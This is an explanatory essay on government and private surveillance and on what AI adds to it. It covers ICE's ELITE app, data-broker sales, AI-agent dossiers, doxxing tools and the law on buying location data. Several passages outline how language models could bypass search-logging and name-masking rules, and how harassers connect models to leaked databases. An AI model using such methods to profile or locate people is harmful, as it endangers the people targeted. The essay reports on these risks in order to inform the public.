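Palantir has worked with ICE since the first Obama administration. One of its earlier tools for the agency, FALCON-SA, linked records across government and commercial databases to show connections between people and organisations. Biometric Update reported that, according to an internal email from 2020, FALCON accounts did not close automatically when users left. Former staff could in theory still have accessed sensitive records, including travel histories.

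Palantir's newer tool, Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), helps officers find where people live. Cox (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, obtained a user guide that lists the tool's sources, including the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the citizenship and immigration agency, and CLEAR. The guide does not explain the name CLEAR, but Thomson Reuters sells a data product with that name and has repeatedly had contracts with ICE. Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026) reports that ELITE uses twelve government databases. ICE also plans to pay LexisNexis, another large data broker, millions of dollars for data that it can feed into a Palantir platform, according to 404 Media's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*.

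According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ELITE uses commercial language models to extract addresses in a standard form from the text of rap sheets and warrants, where officers have trouble finding them. Officers then review the resulting leads and share the useful ones with other offices.

The HHS data have caused the most trouble. HHS oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In December 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, let health officials give ICE certain details about immigrants without lawful status, including their addresses. In January the officials sent much more than that. One file covered millions of people, some of them in the country legally, and another, of refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reports what happened next:

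- In late May the judge temporarily stopped the sharing.
- Officials then sent ICE the file of millions again by mistake, while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit.
- ICE deleted it and said it had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January file.
- In July, court filings revealed that ICE had also passed the data to Palantir. ICE had sent the file in a Microsoft Teams chat.

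Palantir says it purged the file on the government's instructions. The filings do not show that the file ever went into ELITE. But an ICE official told the court that the agency could not easily promise that it had found every version, so a court order to delete data may come too late to work. The sharing could also harm people whom ICE never looks for. Experts told Fortune (2026) that immigrant families might avoid health care, and that separating Medicaid records by legal status is difficult.

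### What the officer sees

ELITE opens on a map of possible deportation targets. When an officer selects someone, the app shows the person's name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and full address, along with the source of the address. It also gives the address a confidence score out of 100. The guide's examples are 98.95 and 77.25.

The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. If 77.25 were a true probability, about 23 of every 100 such addresses would be wrong, compared with one in 100 at the higher score. Nothing published shows that anyone has checked the scores against what officers found at the addresses, so the two decimal places may suggest more precision than the scores have. Even a perfect score would only mean that the person lives there, not that ICE may lawfully arrest them.

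Matthew Elliston, a senior ICE official, said at a trade show in May 2026 that agents could use their iPhones to access a list of 20 million people, according to attendees who spoke to 404 Media. The Pew Research Center estimated that 14 million immigrants were living in the United States without authorisation in 2023. If both figures are roughly right, the list probably includes several million people who live in the country lawfully, have left or appear more than once.

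### From the map to an arrest

The best evidence of how officers use ELITE comes from a lawsuit in Oregon. On February 4, 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration agents there to stop arresting people without warrants unless they were likely to escape, as Rush (2026) reported in *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon*. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the opinion that followed on February 27 and the sworn testimony it drew on.

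One officer compared ELITE to Google Maps, with markers for people who had an "immigration nexus". The term could cover anyone who had earlier contact with the immigration authorities, even people who had immigrated legally and become citizens. Testimony also described the app's leads as generally "not accurate".

ICE's Portland office sent a team to an apartment complex in Woodburn. An officer called it "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal record or an immigration nexus. Agents picked licence plates at random and had a colleague look them up. They saw a man get into a white van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. The team later said it had suspected smuggling or trafficking, an explanation the judge called unfounded and pretextual.

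During the arrests, an officer photographed the lead plaintiff, known in court as M-J-M-A-, and searched for her face with another app, Mobile Fortify. It returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her. A second photograph returned a different person.

Each piece of this evidence was weak. A marker on the map might be wrong or refer to a citizen, the van's owner might not be driving it, and the face search gave two different answers. Each step seems to have encouraged the agents to continue, although none established who they were dealing with. They were also under pressure to make arrests. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight a day.

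The ruling is preliminary, and the legality of ELITE itself was not at issue. The judge found that ICE had probably broken the law by failing to assess whether each person was likely to escape, a failure that could occur with or without an app. Government lawyers replied that a January memo had fixed the problem by requiring agents to make and record that assessment every time. The judge doubted that agents were following the memo. The case also does not establish how often ELITE leads to mistaken stops elsewhere, and ICE has published no figures on this.

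### Two descriptions of the same tool

Palantir describes ELITE differently. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) wrote that the tool finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges. It denied that the tool is meant to find places where many possible targets live. It also said that the data help officers see whether a court has blocked someone's removal or whether the person has a legal status that prevents it. If that is true, the tool could prevent some wrongful arrests.

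EFF replied that the Oregon testimony and the leaked user guide contradict this account. The guide's instructions for "Special Operations" are to turn off the filters and display every target in a data set. EFF added that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latin American people with neither a criminal history nor a removal order. That figure covers all ICE arrests and doesn't show how many involved ELITE, so it is weaker evidence than the testimony and the guide. Palantir may have described the tool's intended purpose correctly, but ICE has also used it more broadly.

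DHS first presumed that ELITE was a "high-impact" AI system, then decided that it was not, which spared it from stricter risk checks. DHS reasoned that the tool produces only standardised addresses, and that officers do not rely mainly on these for important decisions. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points out that this reasoning conflicts with reports of how officers use the tool. It also fits poorly with Palantir's statement that the tool helps officers judge whether a person can be deported. DHS's description may be accurate for the language model, which only extracts addresses, but officers use the whole app, including the map, dossiers and scores.

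### New hires and the missing assessment

ICE added more than 12,000 employees in a hiring surge that began in 2025, and Reuters found that thousands of them were working before their background checks had cleared. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, September 2026) reported that these officers could also use ELITE. Five ICE officials from different regions said the app came standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer hired during the surge said it was among the first apps new officers received, and that some colleagues "should've never been hired". Some new officers had been waiting almost a year for clearance.

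A headline on Direct Message News implied that all 12,000 had access before their checks cleared, which goes further than the reporting. The officials spoke anonymously, and neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus. Nobody has published evidence that an uncleared officer misused ELITE, but an officer with a grudge could use it to look up an address in seconds.

DHS had also not published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE. A 2002 law requires federal agencies to assess new technology that handles personal information and to publish the result. The assessment would normally describe which data the tool holds, who can search it and what people can do if their record is wrong.

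The gap is part of a wider decline in privacy impact assessments at DHS. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer, told the Intercept that the department had published one in the past year, compared with 228 in her three and a half years in the post, or about 65 a year. FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* counted three new ones between January and August 2026, so Callahan's figure for the past year may be slightly low, but both counts are far below the earlier rate.

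One of the three assessments covers Helix, a Secret Service system that combines video, face recognition and licence plate data around protected sites such as the White House. The public learned from it that the agency searches only for the faces of "people of interest" and cannot fully prevent false matches. The assessment does not define "people of interest" or explain how the system will be audited, but it at least gave critics something specific to object to.

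### The case for these tools, and how much they help

Penlink says customers use its products to find kidnapped children, fight human and drug trafficking, and identify possible terrorist threats. Speed can matter greatly in a kidnapping. The Tucson case suggests that location data can give police leads they would otherwise struggle to find. New Zealand's immigration service used Tangles from 2019 to 2024, and an internal audit recorded a known people smuggler among the targets.

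ICE claims gains in efficiency. Elliston said that investigative work that had taken hours now took 10 to 15 minutes, according to Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026). Latin Times reports that he also said Palantir had raised the agency's success rate in locating people. Both reports relay what attendees at the trade show told 404 Media. The claims are plausible, because searching a dozen databases one at a time is slow, but locating more people is a benefit only if the agency is looking for the right people.

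Police figures mostly measure how often officers use such software. The Los Angeles police searched their Cobwebs system, which included Webloc, 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023, but the figures do not show how many searches solved a case. The Texas Department of Public Safety found only seven investigative reports from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned Tangles or its maker. The Texas Observer asked 80 public defenders' offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers about Tangles, and nobody could point to a court record that mentioned it. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that either the software was a waste of money or the police were hiding it from judges and defendants, though both could be true.

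Vendors also point to access logs. Palantir says that its platforms permanently record every interaction, so an agency can investigate misuse. This is an advantage over paper files, which anyone with a key could read without leaving a trace. But a log mainly helps if somebody outside the team reviews it. An uncleared officer who has permission to use ELITE leaves the same kind of entry as anyone else, and a search made out of spite may look the same as one made for work. EFF asked Palantir what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed as a result, and says it got no specific examples.

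### What language models add

Agencies can use language models to read the free text in their own files. ELITE does this in a limited way: its model extracts addresses, which an officer can check against the original document.

Analysts normally start with a name and look up what that person has done, but a model could also let them search for people who fit a description. The model might read every post in a collection and list the authors who seem likely to join a protest against ICE, even if none of them ever used the word "protest".

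| Use of a language model | Status |
|---|---|
| Extracting addresses from rap sheets and warrants | Documented at ICE |
| Helping analysts with investigations through Penlink's CoAnalyst | Hungary's security services have bought licences |
| Running on the Pentagon's classified networks | Agreed with eight companies in May 2026, but the uses are mostly secret |
| Identifying people from what they write | Shown by researchers |
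| Listing people by political opinion | Warning |
| Working out masked names in intelligence reports | Warning |

*AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Just Security's second article on the subject, describes two ways AI could bypass protections for Americans. US agencies that spy on foreigners also collect many messages from Americans, and their rules restrict searches for a particular American. These restrictions apply when someone types in an identifier, such as a name or email address, which the system records. A model that searches by meaning could find the same person without an identifier. Intelligence reports also usually replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst who wants the name must formally request it. A model might deduce the name from context, leaving no request on file.

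Agencies could partly fix this by recording every question they ask a model and every document it opens. They would also need to change the rules, because a complete record is of little use if those rules restrict only searches for named people.

Errors would also be harder to catch. An officer can visit an address and discover that the score was wrong, but if someone flagged as a future threat never attacks anybody, the agency cannot tell whether the model was mistaken or something changed the person's mind. A system could therefore be wrong about many people for years without anyone being able to prove it.

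Governments have sorted residents by their politics before. During the Vietnam War, the US Army monitored and infiltrated civil rights, anti-war and women's liberation groups. It used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 people per agent. At that rate, a list of 20 million people would have taken about 300,000 agents. The comparison is rough because the Army's agents gathered much of their material in person, while ELITE draws on existing records. Those records are a large part of why such a list now takes little labor to compile.

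More recent cases involve tools that agencies still use. In 2020 DHS used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon, according to an internal report. That year, a training manual from the tool's developer, Cobwebs, used Black Lives Matter activists and a journalist as example targets. Two years later, after a change of government, another manual explained how to target the January 6 protesters. The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance has also called the FBI's violations of its search rules "persistent and widespread". The violations included searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors. Officials did this by typing in names. The history gives some reason to take warnings about searching by opinion seriously, although nobody has yet documented such a search with a language model.

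### European agencies and advertising data

European governments buy this kind of data too, but the public knows much less about it. At least three Hungarian intelligence services have used Webloc since 2022, the first confirmed case of a European state using advertising data for surveillance. According to Interface, the services were also trying to build their own similar system. People familiar with Hungarian intelligence told the news site VSquare that they feared the services could use such technology against journalists and opposition politicians, because no judge oversees how they collect intelligence. The sources did not describe a particular target.

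Evidence from other countries comes mainly from official watchdogs. Norway's oversight committee concluded that the intelligence service had acted unlawfully by buying metadata from companies without a clear legal basis. The defence ministry now applies the same procedures to such purchases as to openly available information. In the Netherlands, the oversight body reported in 2024 that the intelligence services had acquired several bulk data sets containing tens of millions of entries, mostly from the internal systems of companies and institutions. Its reports from 2018 and 2024 show a marked increase in the services' reliance on private data. Austria's interior ministry has bought Tangles but will not say whether it also uses Webloc.

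Citizen Lab and its partners sent 96 freedom of information requests to European authorities. Of the British police forces that replied, five said they held no information about Webloc and 39 would neither confirm nor deny it. Many forces give the latter answer to any question about surveillance, so it does not show that they use the tool. Europol, the EU's police agency, confirmed that it had information about Webloc but refused to release it.

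Even official watchdogs may not know what commercial data intelligence agencies buy. Interface surveyed intelligence oversight practitioners from eleven democracies. All but one delegation said that nobody informed them when agencies signed new contracts for commercial data, and none could delay or block a contract. None had inspected how agencies passed such data to partners at home or abroad. The Norwegian and Dutch findings may therefore reflect the quality of oversight in those two countries more than how common the practice is elsewhere.

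### El Salvador and Xinjiang

El Salvador's national police bought Tangles and Webloc in December 2020, along with Lynx, a tool for running fake online accounts. They paid a Mexican reseller $680,000 and used the products from at least January 2021 to January 2022, according to the news outlet El Faro. In its proposal, the reseller stressed the importance of identifying the person behind each phone and suggested sending "ground forces" to places connected with a suspect. These documents do not show whom the police followed.

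The consequences are much better documented in Xinjiang, a region of western China where authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and visits by officials to people's homes. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the police app and had a security firm reverse engineer it for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app sent officials instructions to investigate people for behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity or a phone registered to someone else.

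In one week in June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. Officials detained about two thirds of them, sending 15,683 to internment camps, which they called "education and training", and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

The platform did this years before modern language models existed, and many of the app's rules were very simple. The police could search everyone's records and detain people without having to persuade an independent court that the list was right. In Oregon, officers had to answer questions about their map under oath, and the public learned from this that the map's leads were often wrong.

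## Companies, private investigators and individuals

Private users can buy much of the same data as the immigration agents in Oregon who had to explain their map to a judge, but these users seldom have to explain their searches to anyone.

### What data brokers sell

Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, collected and sold precise locations from hundreds of millions of mobile devices, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Kochava linked the locations to people's names, email addresses, home addresses and phone numbers, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) reports. If so, customers would not have needed to re-identify people themselves. The FTC feared that buyers could see who had visited a clinic, a place of worship or an addiction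 recovery centre. Kochava agreed to a settlement in May 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation objects that the proposed order does not ban the company from using sensitive data itself, or explicitly stop it from keeping the data indefinitely.

Brokers may ask very little about who is buying. *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (Sherman, 2025) describes a test that the US Defense Department funded. Sherman's team set up two websites, one based in the United States and one in Singapore, and asked American brokers for data on military personnel. The team bought names, contact details, and financial and health data on thousands of serving members, for as little as 12 cents each. At that price, records on all of the roughly 1.3 million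 active-duty personnel would cost about $156,000, less than SkyFi charges for a year of ship positions.

Brokers also sell guesses about people. Sherman cites an analysis of advertising auctions that found categories such as "People who work in the Pentagon". A wrong guess costs an advertiser a fraction of a cent, so nobody has much reason to check it, but the person it describes may lose far more if an employer or insurer relies on it.

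Insurers have used data from cars. General Motors allegedly recorded the positions of millions of vehicles every three seconds and sold the location data along with data on how people drove. The coordinates had six decimal places, or a precision of about 11 centimetres, though ordinary satellite navigation is accurate only to a few metres. The FTC alleged that consumer reporting agencies bought the driving data and that insurers used the agencies' reports to set premiums or refuse cover. Such data may not distinguish a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child from one who follows other cars too closely.

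### Screening applicants and setting prices

In January 2026 two workers sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants for large companies. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that the company secretly collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the alleged sources include social media profiles, and Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) also reports allegations that Eightfold gathered data on more than a billion workers and that low-ranked applicants were screened out before any person saw their applications.

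The plaintiffs argue that the scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants had a right to know about them and correct mistakes. They do not claim that the scores were biased. Even with that right, applicants would find some of what Eightfold produces difficult to correct. The software labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Applicants can prove the dates of a job but not that they are team players. The case had reached a federal court by April, and the plaintiffs still had to prove their claims.

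There is less evidence about prices. In January 2025 the FTC published early findings on six firms that help shops target prices and discounts. The Record reported that the six worked with as many as 250 clients, from grocers to clothing chains, and that some of the firms said they could set different prices using detailed data about individual shoppers. The FTC gave a hypothetical example of a new parent who sees higher prices for baby products.

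The FTC redacted much of what it published, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, and has never released the full study, according to TechSpot. TechSpot also reports that the grocery delivery company Instacart let retailers test different prices on individual shoppers in four cities. Such tests show that two people can pay different prices for the same item, but not that either price was based on personal data. We therefore know that firms sell the ability to vary prices by shopper, but not how often shoppers pay more because of it. Shoppers can't easily find out, because they see only their own price. In August 2026 the FTC proposed that businesses disclose when a price is personalised and what types of data they used, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

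### Watching critics and organisers

Some companies have watched particular people. In 2019 members of eBay's security staff harassed a Massachusetts couple whose online newsletter criticised the company. They sent live insects and a funeral wreath to the couple's home, threatened them online and travelled to Massachusetts to follow them. In 2024 eBay agreed to pay $3 million to resolve criminal charges, according to the US Justice Department. In 2020 Motherboard reported that Amazon had advertised for intelligence analysts to track "labor organizing threats". Amazon withdrew the adverts and called them a mistake.

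Neither case depended on language models. The harm in the eBay campaign came from a security department with time and a travel budget, and finding the couple was probably easier than the rest. An AI agent could let a similar department monitor posts by thousands of critics, though no comparable court case seems to have involved such an agent yet.

### Private intelligence firms

Private intelligence firms check business partners, trace missing people and look for evidence for lawsuits, among other things. Their clients include law firms, companies, wealthy individuals and governments. Much of this work is online research.

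Paleka and colleagues' comparison of AI agents with professional investigators gives some idea of how prices might change. According to a Russian news report, SecurityLab's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), they hired three investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers.

| Who investigated | Average cost per investigation | Questions answered correctly |
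|---|---|---|
| Professionals, in about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| AI agent | $16 | 55% |
| AI agent with a larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the professionals could. The professionals were allowed to use paid databases and AI, but not to interview witnesses or visit places, which clients often pay them to do. The test also did not show how they would have done with more time.

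The agents' work needed checking, as about 97% of the volunteers who read their dossiers found at least one error. In a close review of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false, or about nine in a dossier of 300 statements. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements assessed could have done serious harm, which would be about one of those nine. One dossier listed the family cat, which had a Facebook page, as the volunteer's sister. Another contained a false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career.

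Volunteers estimated that a dossier would take 30 hours of human work, which would cost $2,160 at the investigators' average rate. An agent can produce one for about $100, and five hours of professional checking would add $360, so a firm could charge about a fifth of the old price. It would need fewer people to search databases but would still need people to interview witnesses and testify in court. These figures are only calculations from one small test, and firms have published little about how AI has changed their staffing or fees.

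Companies that sell to police are building similar tools. Clearview AI, which runs a face search service for law enforcement, is testing a prototype called InquiryIQ. It starts from a face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. Clearview says that people would have to verify the results and that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found something. But if the first match is wrong, the tool could produce an accurate dossier on the wrong person, and an investigator could confirm every address and employer in it without discovering the mistake.

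Another company, Massive Blue, sells police AI personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. 404 Media obtained a presentation the company gave to the Texas Department of Public Safety. The presentation listed school safety and human trafficking among the product's uses. As of the summer before the report, the product had not led to any known arrests.

In the worst documented case of harm, a Mexican drug cartel hired a hacker in 2018. According to a Justice Department report that Sherman cites, the hacker watched people enter and leave the US embassy in Mexico City, picked out an FBI official, and combined the official's call records and phone locations with footage from the city's cameras. The report says the cartel used the information to intimidate and in some cases kill potential informants. The phone records and camera footage were not open-source, but the harm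 came from combining them.

### Stalking and doxxing

Doxxing means publishing someone's personal information to harass or intimidate them. Barnett (2026) notes in *Doxxing Safety Pt I* that it is hard to prevent because people can often do it using legal and accessible means.

People who harass others now use AI to gather personal information about their targets. SecurityLab's *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* (2026) reports that the research group Open Measures found discussions of at least three AI doxxing tools, the first from October 2025, on an anonymous far-right image board. The developers connected existing language models to search services and databases of leaked records, so not all the material was open-source. A user enters a name or another detail, and the tool looks for email addresses, accounts and locations that could identify the person. In March 2026 one developer released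 a doxxing agent and called it fully autonomous.

Open Measures found finished dossiers on at least four private individuals, but SecurityLab does not report what happened to those people. Members use the board to coordinate threats, and some had warned each other that the models mixed people up and invented details. These mistakes may protect the intended target, but harassers can also end up at a stranger's home because of them.

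Stalking by strangers does not require AI. Komando (2026), in *On social media, he saw a woman he'd never met*, describes two men whom police arrested within two weeks of each other in different US states. Each had allegedly tracked down a woman he had noticed on social media but never met. The account does not mention AI, and two arrests can't establish the trend that Komando claims. There seem to be no good figures for 2025 or 2026 on how often stalkers use AI to find people.

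The dossier study shows what a stalker could gain from AI agents. One volunteer thought his home address was nowhere online, but according to Paleka and colleagues, the agent worked it out from his email domain, which contained an abbreviation of the street name and the house number. A determined person might have noticed this too, but the agent can look for such clues about anyone.

### Fraud aimed at a chosen victim

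Criminals profiled their victims before they had AI agents. Casoria and Romano list eight campaigns that relied on social media. North Korean hackers posed as recruiters and offered software developers fake jobs to infect their computers. The group Scattered Spider worked out who did what at the casino companies MGM and Caesars, then phoned IT help desks to get into accounts. In these cases, the attackers used staff profiles to choose whom to approach and a story that person might believe.

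The evidence that AI makes such attacks better comes mainly from experiments. Casoria and Romano cite one in which an automated system researched people and wrote them deceptive emails. As many people clicked on the links in these emails as in emails written by human experts. Casoria and Romano's own system predicted better than chance which personalised approaches volunteers would prefer. They did not try to defraud anyone, so their result measures how well an attacker could tailor a message, not how many people would fall for it.

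The cost of AI-run scams may matter more than their quality. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) simulated romance scams, in which a fraudster pretends to love the victim and then asks for money. The leading commercial models refused, and very small models were not capable enough. Medium-sized open models did the work for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. At that cost, a gang could approach ten times as many people on the same budget, or spend weeks on people whose savings were once too small to justify the effort. The experiment took place in an artificial online environment, so it does not show how much money real victims would lose.

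### Apps that identify faces and places

Consumer services such as PimEyes let anyone carry out parts of this process. In 2024 two Harvard students demonstrated face search with smart glasses. They sent video from the glasses to a face search engine, used a language model to pick out a name from the results, and looked up the person's address on a people-search site. They identified strangers this way but did not release their code.

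GeoSpy, a tool that estimates where a photograph was taken, was open to the public until early 2025. Its developer closed public access after journalists found that some users had asked for help locating particular women. That probably stopped some casual misuse, although general-purpose models can do much the same.

### Newsrooms, sanctions researchers and human rights groups

Investigators who serve the public use many of the same methods. Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, used a data broker's free sample to find out where a colleague had been, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026). The sample covered only two weeks of 2025. Such reporting shows the public what brokers give away, but someone else could use the same file to trace a reporter to a confidential source.

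Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, infiltrated a North Korean hiring scam and published the tools and methods it used. Software developers can now learn to recognise a fake recruiter, and other reporters can repeat the work. Indicator also helped launch an app that suggests tools for an investigation. C4ADS gave governments leads on companies that supply weapons programmes. Human rights researchers obtained the police app from Xinjiang.

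These groups usually sign their work and show their evidence, so the people they name can reply or sue. Someone who posts a dossier on an anonymous board faces neither risk. Intentions alone are a poor guide to whether exposing people is justified. The hacking collective Anonymous exposed roughly 1,000 members of extremist groups, which many people would see as a public service, but anyone it named by mistake would have had little chance to reply.

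### What large firms can do that individuals can't

The four tests of surveillance power mostly favour large firms, whose biggest advantage is data. Only a carmaker can record millions of cars every three seconds, while an individual is limited to public posts, leaks and what brokers will sell. AI has almost removed the difference between companies and individuals in their ability to analyse data, since a stalker can rent much the same models as a company.

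Large firms can also reject applicants or raise prices for many people at once, and those people may never know. A single harasser can reach only a few people but can do them much worse harm, so four dossiers on a hostile forum may be more dangerous than a million shopping profiles.

Firms can keep their methods from the people they profile by calling them trade secrets. Individuals are much less successful at hiding. In Paleka and colleagues' study, one volunteer planted false details online, including the wrong birth year and home town and an invented girlfriend. The agent wrote in its dossier that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring things. According to 爱范儿, only the girlfriend had any effect, and checking whether she existed used just 5% more of the agent's budget.

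A regulator can, however, find a company and demand its records, as the FTC did with the six pricing firms. Someone who posts a stranger's address under a pseudonym may be harder to hold responsible than a company with a billion profiles, because the victim would first have to identify the harasser, perhaps with the same kind of agent.

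## The law on buying and combining data

Laws can limit surveillance at five points: when a company collects data, when it sells them, when a government buys them, when someone combines them with other records, and when an official uses the result. Suppose a US federal agency buys a month of app location data on 200,000 phones in one city, then uses a language model to identify people who attended a protest there, none of whom it suspects of a crime. The model finds the phones that were at the protest, locates each one overnight, and matches those addresses to names.

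No US rule clearly stops this. The law differs for some other buyers, or if the agency orders a company to hand over the data instead of paying for them.

| Who gets the data, and how | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| A US federal agency buys them | Possibly a 1974 ban on recording people's political activity |
| A US federal agency orders a company to hand them over | It needs a warrant, which requires evidence of a crime |
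| Police in Montana buy them | State law sends them to a court first |
| A company owned by the Chinese state buys them | Federal rules forbid the sale |
| Police in an EU country buy them | Probably unlawful unless a national law specifically allows it |
| An intelligence service in an EU country buys them | Mainly national law, though the seller may be breaking EU law |

### Collection

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant for a search, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. If what the police do doesn't count as a search, they don't need a warrant.

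For decades, under the third-party doctrine, US courts held that the government did not conduct a Fourth Amendment search when it obtained a company's records about its customers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank held. The Court reasoned that he had given the bank this information voluntarily and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers that people dial.

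*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court called this a search because location records reveal far more than dialled numbers do, and because people don't really choose to share them when they can hardly live without a phone. The justices did not decide whether police could take less than a week of records without a warrant.

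In June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument in *Chatrie v. United States* that two hours of phone locations were too few to need a warrant. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google found 19. Officers narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google named the three owners, including Okello Chatrie. Six justices rejected the government's argument, five of them in an opinion by Elena Kagan. They reasoned that even two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that police were choosing those hours from a record of everywhere the phone had been.

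The Court left open whether this warrant was valid. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes three standards that lower courts could adopt. The strictest would require probable cause that everyone inside the geofence committed the crime, which would rule out most geofence warrants. A looser one, which Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised at the hearing, would require only that everyone there could provide evidence, as a suspect or as a witness. If someone broke a window during a protest march, police could then argue that the whole crowd were witnesses. Under the third, courts would judge each warrant on its facts. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has already held that geofence warrants are always unconstitutional.

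The agency in the invented case has no crime to investigate, so a warrant requirement would stop it. But *Chatrie* may lead more investigators to use data brokers. Google was the only company known to respond to geofence warrants. In July 2025 it moved its location histories onto users' own phones, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants.

### Sale

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars phone companies and online services from simply giving customers' records to the government. But it lets them share many of those records with private companies, and it does not mention data brokers, which can sell the records to anyone, including the government.

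The US also has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC pursues brokers under its power to stop unfair and deceptive practices. In January 2024 it announced an order against X-Mode, the broker that had sold location data from apps to military customers. The order bans X-Mode from selling data on sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. It also requires procedures to keep customers from linking the data to political demonstrations. Few other American rules come as close to the invented case as this requirement does.

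However, an FTC order binds only the company it names. A government agency could buy from a different broker, and some orders have exceptions for government customers. For example, a December 2024 order bars Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel from selling sensitive location data, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. A handful of brokers, including Kochava, are under such orders. The FTC can add more, but it has to investigate each one.

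California's Delete Act of 2023 lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker through a state website. Some people may need to look up their phone's advertising ID, since a broker may know a phone only by that ID. Since August 2026, brokers have had to check for new requests at least every 45 days, and they face fines of $200 a day for each request they ignore. The law should help people who use it, but it would remove few phones from the agency's purchase unless a large share of the city's residents had signed up, and requests don't affect data the agency already holds.

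Maryland and Oregon have gone further and banned the sale of precise location data, with or without a request. These bans are probably the strongest American limits on the sale itself. But they protect only those states' residents and exempt smaller companies.

Federal law strictly limits data sales to rival states. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars brokers from selling sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 covers a few more countries and applies to precise locations from more than 1,000 American devices. Buyers elsewhere face much looser limits. A company in Singapore, like the fake one that Sherman's team used to buy data on soldiers, would mainly have to promise not to resell the data to the listed countries.

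The Justice Department's rule applies even if the data are anonymised or pseudonymised. The government therefore accepts that a file of phone locations with no names attached can endanger Americans when a Chinese company buys it. That makes it harder for US agencies to argue that the same file is harmless when they buy it.

### Purchase by the government

Agencies say that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* do not apply to purchases because in both cases the government had compelled companies to hand over records. On this view, an agency that buys location data is doing only what any advertiser may do. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* observes that access then depends on whether officials have the budget instead of whether they have probable cause. ICE has also argued that its data raise no constitutional concerns because they are tied to advertising IDs instead of phone numbers. Laperruque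 and Ringrose call this spurious, since it is possible to work out whom each ID belongs to.

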